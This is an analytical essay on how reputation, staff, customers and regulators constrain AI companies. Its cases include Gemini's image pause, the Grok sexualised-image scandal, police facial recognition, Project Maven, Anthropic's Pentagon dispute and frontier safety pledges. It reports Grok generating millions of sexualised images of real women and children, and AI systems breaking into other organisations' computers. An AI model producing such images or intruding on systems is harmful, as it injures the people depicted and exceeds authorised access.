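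Google's pause on generating images of people is a clearer case of reputational self-regulation than LaMDA. The pictures were lawful, no regulator had ordered Google to stop, and the company gave up a function it had just launched. The pause lasted about six months. In late August, Google began restoring the function, starting with paying customers.

The suspension also required little sacrifice from Google. Gemini continued to answer questions and generate images of everything except people, and Google kept developing more powerful models. Anyone who wanted a picture of a person could use a competitor's generator.

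### What happened with Grok

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, owned both Grok and the social network X. Grok has a public account on X, and in late December 2025 users began asking it to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results where anyone could see them. The requests multiplied on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

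Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find images of women in a sample of 525,000 and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

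The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, which implies about 3 million in all. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the total could be roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

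The group's estimate is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and included any picture of someone in underwear or swimwear. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group also did not separate altered photographs of real people from wholly invented images, so not all of the 3 million images were abusive. Even so, the total was far larger than the 43,000 videos hosted at its 2023 peak by Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people.

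A third study, by the European research group AI Forensics, started before Musk's post and examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The practice was therefore already common by the end of December, and Musk's post made it more so.

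### Who acted before each change

X first put the responsibility on its users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). It also removed the media tab from Grok's account, which made the pictures harder to browse but no harder to create. More substantial restrictions came after governments became involved.

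| Change to Grok | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January: on X, only paying users can make images | On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, demanded an explanation by 9 January |
| 14 January: on X, no images of real people in revealing clothing | Britain's prime minister condemned the images, Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January |
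| During 2026: limits on images in Grok's separate app and website | Further contact with Ofcom |

The European Commission had also ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. X had good reason to take Ofcom seriously, because the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, as Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from a site, or to block the site in Britain.

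The threat of legal action is the best explanation for X's two main restrictions, because X introduced each within days of an official deadline or a formal investigation. The timing does not prove that regulators caused the changes. Victims, campaigners and reporters had protested first, and without them the regulators might have known little about the problem.

Customers are a less likely cause. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the network's history. He did not mention the images, and other news that week, including the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, may explain much of the traffic. Still, with engagement at a record high, X had little reason to think its users were leaving in disgust.

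Advertisers and app stores could have acted without waiting for a regulator. Most people install X and Grok through Apple's and Google's app stores, and American senators publicly asked the two companies to remove both apps. Apple and Google may have pressed xAI privately, and some advertisers may have quietly stopped buying ads, so either group could have influenced xAI in ways the public timeline doesn't show. But many large advertisers had already left X after Musk bought it in 2022, so it had less advertising left to lose.

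The case only partly counts as reputational self-regulation, because many of the images were probably illegal. X came closest to self-regulation when it restricted pictures that some countries' laws may allow, such as those of adults in swimwear.

British law left a gap for chatbots, so Ofcom could not investigate images that users created on Grok's separate app and website. Even so, in its October 2026 update, Ofcom credits its contact with the company for a block on revealing images of real people, introduced around the time the investigation began. The block cannot have worked well at first, because on 22 January Conger and colleagues found that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters later found Grok producing sexualised images of people even after users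 said the subjects had not consented.

Researchers could count the January images only because Grok had posted them publicly. Once users moved to the app, outsiders had no comparable way to measure what they made. X can also limit scrutiny of its public posts. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of non-consensual sexual images on the network extended well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

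### Why xAI had less to lose than Google

Google suspended its image generator within days over pictures that were mainly embarrassing. xAI took longer to act, although its tool was harming identifiable women and children, and at first it only limited the feature to paying customers. Google's business depends on a reputation for reliable information. xAI had advertised Grok's image generator with a "spicy" mode, so a scandal about sexual pictures was much less at odds with its reputation.

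Scandal may even have brought xAI attention. French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le Monde report cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). This suspicion is unproven, and there is stronger evidence that xAI invested little in safety. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

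European law requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She points out that such reports are of little use if the company can choose which services to leave out.

By December 2026 the European investigation had produced no decision, and in October Ofcom was still deciding whether X had broken the law. The threat of punishment had worked within about a week, but neither regulator had carried it out after eleven months, so the next company to consider such a feature may fear them less.

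A European Union ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. The EU moved to outlaw these systems after the outrage over Grok, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Companies can be fined up to 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing about such tools on the day the ban took effect.

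Nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the European Union after its ban on AI nudification began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). Most of these sites have even less reputation to lose than xAI. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images of themselves online at the time. Many of the others' names or portraits appeared on pages advertising a tool for making such images.

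Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from small, often offshore sites, while the strictest European duties apply only to the largest platforms. Restraining Grok did not make the pictures hard to produce, but it was still worthwhile because the obscure sites could not spread them to X's audience.

### Whether customers could stop AI development

In 2023 a researcher who had studied the European protests against modified crops considered whether similar campaigns could stop companies from developing AI. The researcher had taken part in AI protests and so had reason to hope that they could, but thought it unlikely because the companies were not working for near-term profit, AI had too many uses to boycott, and many of the products were free.

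The first reason was strong at the time. OpenAI lost $540 million in 2022 and expected no quick profit, so it had few sales to lose in a boycott. By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, The Business Times reported, so a boycott could now cost it money. If a million subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled, OpenAI would lose $240 million a year, or about 0.6% of that revenue. If investors valued the company at twenty times its revenue, its value would fall by almost $5 billion.

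That might persuade managers to drop an unpopular feature or contract, but it would not persuade them to stop developing AI, because OpenAI has no other large business. L has grown with its revenue, but so has G, the profit it would give up by stopping. Google could leave LaMDA unreleased in 2021 and rely on its income from search advertising, whereas an AI company that stopped developing its models would probably lose most of its value.

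The argument that AI has too many uses to boycott has become stronger, because companies have built it into search engines, office software and social networks, and many people use it without choosing to. But a boycott can target a single company, as the 2026 boycott of ChatGPT did. Such a boycott is easy to join because people can quickly switch to another chatbot, but it does little to slow the industry because they often do. By contrast, British supermarkets that gave up modified soya replaced it with ordinary soya.

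The third reason was always weaker than it looked. Google's search engine was free too, yet the company feared losing its users' trust because it earns money by showing them advertisements. Free chatbot users can also be valuable as an audience for advertisers, future subscribers or evidence of growth. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and investors would notice if that number fell sharply. But each free user also uses computing power that the company pays for, so losing some of them could save it money in the short run. Losing free users is still a threat to the company, but a weaker one than losing subscribers.

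The same researcher thought that campaigns might still persuade AI companies to adopt particular safety measures. Google's suspension of AI-generated images of people supports this. The restrictions on Grok do too, although governments did much more to bring those about. Both companies could make these concessions without giving up the models that generated the images.

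## AI for police and armed forces

Police and armed forces also buy AI, and a boycott can do little about it. These buyers are few and powerful, and they often buy in secret. The people who suffer from a mistake, such as a man the police wrongly arrest or a civilian near a bombed building, have usually bought nothing from the company that supplied the software. When a company refuses to sell to the state, it tends to do so because of pressure from its staff or its managers' own convictions. Refusing can also anger a government that can hurt the company far more than shoppers can.

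### The facial recognition withdrawals of June 2020

Facial recognition software compares a picture, perhaps from a security camera, with a database of known faces and lists the most likely matches. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misjudged 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misjudged more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Later that year the American Civil Liberties Union tested face matching, a different task, and found that Amazon's program, Rekognition, wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs. Amazon replied that the group had set the threshold for a match too low.

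Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police for two more years, despite objections from civil liberties groups and some of its staff. In 2019 a shareholder proposal to stop sales to governments won 2.4% of the vote. Then a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, protests spread across the United States, and three large companies withdrew within four days.

| Company and date | What it gave up | For how long | What has happened since |
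|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 8 June 2020 | "General purpose" facial recognition software, for all customers | No end date | Won a British government contract in 2023 that includes face matching |
| Amazon, 10 June 2020 | Police use of Rekognition's facial recognition, except by groups that rescue trafficked people and missing children | One year, then "until further notice" from May 2021 | No announced end |
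| Microsoft, 11 June 2020 | Sales of facial recognition to American police departments | Until a national law governs the technology | Congress has not passed such a law |

Amazon's and Microsoft's restraints have lasted more than six years, at least formally, but theirs and IBM's all have gaps. IBM has a £54.7 million British contract for a system that lets police and immigration officials search fingerprints and faces. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the system was not general-purpose and did not carry out mass surveillance. IBM's letter had included these qualifications from the start. Monsanto added "in food crops" to its promise years later, but the qualifying words gave both companies similar latitude.

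Microsoft's promise did not mention federal agencies or foreign police. Amazon's promise did not cover other kinds of image analysis, and in 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search pictures for things such as weapons.

The companies gave up very little money. Microsoft said it had never sold the technology to an American police department. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Amazon's best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, paid about $7 a month for it. Even if 1,000 departments had each paid Amazon $10,000 a year, that $10 million would have been less than 0.004% of its 2019 sales. In the condition q × L > G, G was close to zero, and the protests had suddenly raised q, the chance of blame.

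### Who supplied the police

Clearview AI, a New York start-up, was almost unknown until the New York Times wrote about it in January 2020. It had copied about three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, which let police identify people who had never been arrested. Clearview said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its software in the previous year. By early 2022 it claimed more than 3,100 agencies in the United States were using it.

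Those figures probably overstate how many paying customers Clearview has. BuzzFeed News used internal data to count 1,803 public agencies where somebody had used the software by February 2020, often on a free trial and sometimes without senior officers knowing. Forbes put Clearview's revenue in 2024 at about $16 million a year, which is tiny for Amazon but enough to keep a specialist in business. In September 2025 ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, signed a $3.75 million contract with the company.

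Clearview was growing before the three companies withdrew, and they had sold the police very little, so it did not exactly replace them. Police who wanted facial recognition had little need for Amazon, because other specialists, such as NEC of Japan and Idemia of France, had supplied police for years. Software from DataWorks Plus, a small company in South Carolina, had already led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, Robert Williams, in January 2020.

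Bad publicity did not put Clearview out of business, and may have advertised it to police. A lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law had more effect. To settle it in 2022, the company agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States, or to the police in Illinois for five years, though police elsewhere could still buy it.

Some suppliers without a consumer brand do limit what their products can do. Axon, which makes police body cameras, decided in 2019 not to put face matching on them after its ethics board advised against it. But in December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people.

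### Project Maven and Google's staff

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. Google supplied some of the software. When its staff found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that said, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The New York Times published the letter in April 2018. About a dozen employees resigned.

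In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract after it ended in 2019. A week later it published principles for its use of AI, which ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still help armed forces with cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

Consumers had almost nothing to do with this. Few people who used Google's search engine had heard of Maven, and there was no significant boycott. The signatories made up less than 4% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees, but they could cause trouble that customers could not, because they understood the project and could leak documents about it or leave to work for a competitor. Google was also short of AI specialists, and recruits might have stayed away.

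If 100 specialists had left and each had cost $1 million to replace, Google would have lost $100 million, about 11 times the $9 million that one of its executives told staff the contract was worth. But in internal emails published by The Intercept, managers expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, and Google could have tolerated the same loss for that much revenue. The staff may have won partly because they objected before Google depended on the work, just as food companies could refuse the modified potato before they relied on it.

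The Defense Department continued Maven without Google. Palantir, a data company that openly seeks military work, took over a large part of it. In 2024 the department gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software, and a year later it raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. Google's withdrawal probably did not slow the project for long.

### What changed by 2025

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, until 4 February 2025, when the company removed its list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons. In a blog post, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead it. They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together, including on national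 security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law, but these promises are much harder to check than a ban on weapons.

The explanation is plausible, since war in Ukraine and competition with China had changed how many people in the industry saw military work. Google also had a commercial reason, which it did not dwell on in the post. Military demand for AI had grown, and Google's competitors were already meeting it.

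Google employees still objected to military work in 2024, when about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, Time reported. Google did not end them. That April it had fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It had also cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, so ordinary employees had more reason to fear losing theirs.

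Google's best AI researchers still had bargaining power. Such researchers were scarcer than in 2018, and companies were offering some of them enormous pay packages. But a threat to leave is more convincing when a researcher can go somewhere with different policies. By July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A researcher who left one of them over military work would have had to rule out the other three as well.

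In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. In September 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records that The Intercept had sued to obtain and described an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four companies.

### What the Defense Department asked of Anthropic

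Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was an enthusiastic military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the company's terms for the Defense Department had always excluded the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

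In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

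Amodei refused two days later and gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei 2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anybody's life. On weapons, he thought fully autonomous systems might one day prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough.

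The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had "no interest" in the mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Anthropic answered that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing these uses, according to Fortune (2026). The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who would decide on such uses, and only indirectly about any planned operation.

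The limits were also weaker in practice than the argument suggested. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The models also can't be relied on to refuse such work. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reported a later test in which Anthropic's models were among the most likely to mark military targets in images.

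This case fits the definition of reputational self-regulation only in part. Amodei presented the refusal as a matter of conscience, and no customers had demanded it. But Anthropic markets itself as a careful company and recruits people who care about that, so it could have lost customers and staff by giving way. Outsiders cannot tell how much that risk affected the decision.

### The government's measures and two court rulings

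On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Several agencies cut off access within hours. The department formally designated the company in early March under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

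In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government's conduct did not suggest it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating a contract and wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Lin ruled that the department could choose another supplier but could not use these penalties.

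The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, ruled the other way. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary.

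The rulings concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lin accepted evidence that Anthropic could not alter a model once the department had installed it, while the appeals court was worried about how the company might design one before then. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the second designation remains in force, and that its reasoning could extend to other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with government operations.

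In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

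Meanwhile, the Defense Department has been replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to move all classified AI work to other companies' models by October. But the rest of the government can still buy from Anthropic. On 1 December, the company made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved public-sector security teams through an Amazon cloud service for government, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

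### OpenAI's agreement and the QuitGPT boycott

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, which sounded much like the limits Anthropic had just been punished for defending. But the extract OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes, and it barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or department policy already required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its models for the domestic surveillance of Americans.

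Amodei, a competitor who had just lost the business, told his staff that the arrangement was "safety theater". His opinion is not neutral, but a limit that follows the law gives little protection if the worry is that the law permits too much. OpenAI has since stated its limits more firmly. In July it published principles under which its existing defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

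A campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, called QuitGPT, had begun over a political donation by OpenAI's president. The military agreement then gave the campaign a much bigger complaint. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on 28 February, the day after the announcement. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, which Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) linked to the boycott.

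Claude had climbed more than 20 places in under a week, and its American downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Similarweb, the research company that supplied the download figure, cautioned that politics might not be the only cause. The publicity alone must have introduced many people to Claude.

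The 295% rise in deletions probably involved a small share of users, because few people delete an app on an ordinary day. If one user in 2,000 normally does, the rise would bring that to about four in 2,000, or 0.2%. An app-store ranking measures new downloads over a short period, not whether people keep using the app or pay for it.

Consumers rewarded restraint, but these figures cover only a few days, so they cannot show whether the people who left ChatGPT stayed away. Any lasting loss was small compared with the growth in OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI also kept the agreement, though the pressure may have helped improve its wording.

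Staff also objected, with similar results. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the agreement. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a 2026 brief in which employees of OpenAI and Google asked the court to protect Anthropic, a competitor. Google's staff had previously put pressure on their own employer, making it give up a contract in 2018.

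### What the state could withhold

Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. About 420,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in the same amount, and an app at the top of the charts could plausibly gain that many. If the department had done no more than cancel the contract, consumers might have made up the loss.

The government threatened much more than that. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because defence contractors would have to stop using Claude. Anthropic would need more than eight million new subscribers to replace even $2 billion a year. It had a reason to give the court a high estimate, and Lin's ruling removed the broadest measures, so the actual loss should be smaller. But the government did not challenge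 the estimate with evidence of its own.

Business customers made the threat worse. More than a hundred contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration. Corporate buyers of potatoes and wheat had punished suppliers for selling a disputed modified crop, whereas Anthropic's customers were nervous about a supplier that had refused to sell a disputed use of its technology.

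The condition for holding back needs another term when the buyer can retaliate. A company refuses the state only if

q × L > G + r × P

Here r is the chance of punishment and P is what the punishment would cost. Suppose P is $2 billion and G is $100 million a year, treating the whole contract as profit. Even a 10% chance of punishment raises the expected cost of refusing from $100 million to $300 million. For the companies that gave up facial recognition in 2020, both G and r × P were close to zero.

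Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, asked the appeals court in October to reconsider its Anthropic ruling. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic survived its refusal, and its valuation rose while Lin's order protected it, but a smaller company with more government customers might not risk refusing.

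### Whether companies should decide

Many people think private companies should not set such limits, because voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons but not the managers of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI takes the milder position that companies should help inform military decisions but not make them alone.

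The practical version of the argument is more persuasive. A commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work. According to the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company for permission for any exception to its limits. If that is accurate, an executive in San Francisco could have delayed an urgent operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

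Thayer accepts, however, that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", so the disagreement is about selling with conditions. Anthropic's conditions had been part of its terms for about two years, during which the department gave the company a high security clearance and praised its work. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic did not have a veto, because the department could replace it, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors. The objection would be much stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if every supplier imposed the same limit.

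Anthropic's two limits also deserve different treatment. A developer knows more than its customer about how its model fails, so a warning that the model is too unreliable to choose targets is partly technical advice, though a government may decide to accept the risk. Anthropic has no special authority on the political question of whether the state may assemble purchased data into profiles of its citizens. But Congress is part of the elected government too, alongside the executive branch, and it could settle both questions with a law that applied to the department whichever company it bought from. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

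## Promises by frontier AI companies to hold back dangerous models

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have promised to hold back models that are too dangerous to release or even to keep training. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, was about how a customer could use a finished model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, but only after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers. By then both companies had weakened their promises to stop.

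### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their own models for weaknesses by attacking them, share what they learned about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and guard their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer. None of the commitments required a company to withhold a model that did badly in these tests.

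Sixteen companies made a much stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the level it considered intolerable. Each company chose its own limit but promised to publish it by February 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed under its former name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

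In a frontier safety framework, a company sets out its own rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

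A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends safeguards. Top management can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who would have to explain lost revenue therefore also judge whether the company needs to hold back a model.

### How outsiders scored the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each question on which they found enough evidence.

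The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 of the 30 points) and Apple came last with 13% (four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

The scores for the White House commitments mainly measure how much each company tells the public. A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some signatories also hardly developed models, so they had few weights to guard. A company with a high score might have done the same things without the promise. The scores also cannot show whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, because the commitments did not include that promise.

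Companies' own accounts were more flattering. Six of the seven original signatories described their efforts to Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, but none mentioned an audit. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators that her time there had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She had firsthand knowledge of those guardrails but was not a neutral witness, because she had helped to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

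The AI Safety Index covers more than the White House commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' survey answers. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). In the table, "existential safety" covers a company's plans for preventing AI from escaping human control or threatening humanity's survival.

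| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The exact scores deserve some caution. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also rewards companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but they favour companies that cooperate with the institute.

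Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known of these changes on 24 February 2026, the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if a model was about to reach a new capability level before the required safeguards were ready. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company dropped the pause commitment but did not lower any of its existing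 safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. The second was that the American government had done little about AI safety, though Anthropic had hoped it would do more as the danger became clearer. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that defending model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

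The policy also argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused while others continued. In that case, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", in the passage PC Gamer quotes. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The argument that a careful company's pause would increase the danger works only if the pause makes its competitors considerably more dangerous. Suppose the careful company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's model has an independent 5% chance. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. If the careful company pauses and the rival's risk stays the same, the chance falls to 5%. The pause increases the danger only if it raises the rival's risk above 6.9%.

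The rival's risk could rise that much if it depends on the careful company's safety research, or if governments take safety less seriously without a leading company to press for it. The pause could also reduce the rival's risk, because a developer with no close competitor has more time to be careful. Anthropic may be right, but its argument suits it commercially and depends on facts about its competitors that are very hard to measure. Any other company can use the same argument, and no company would pause if they all did.

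*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its promise, and that some concluded such promises were worthless. However, Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments, so the promise was weaker from the start than many people had understood.

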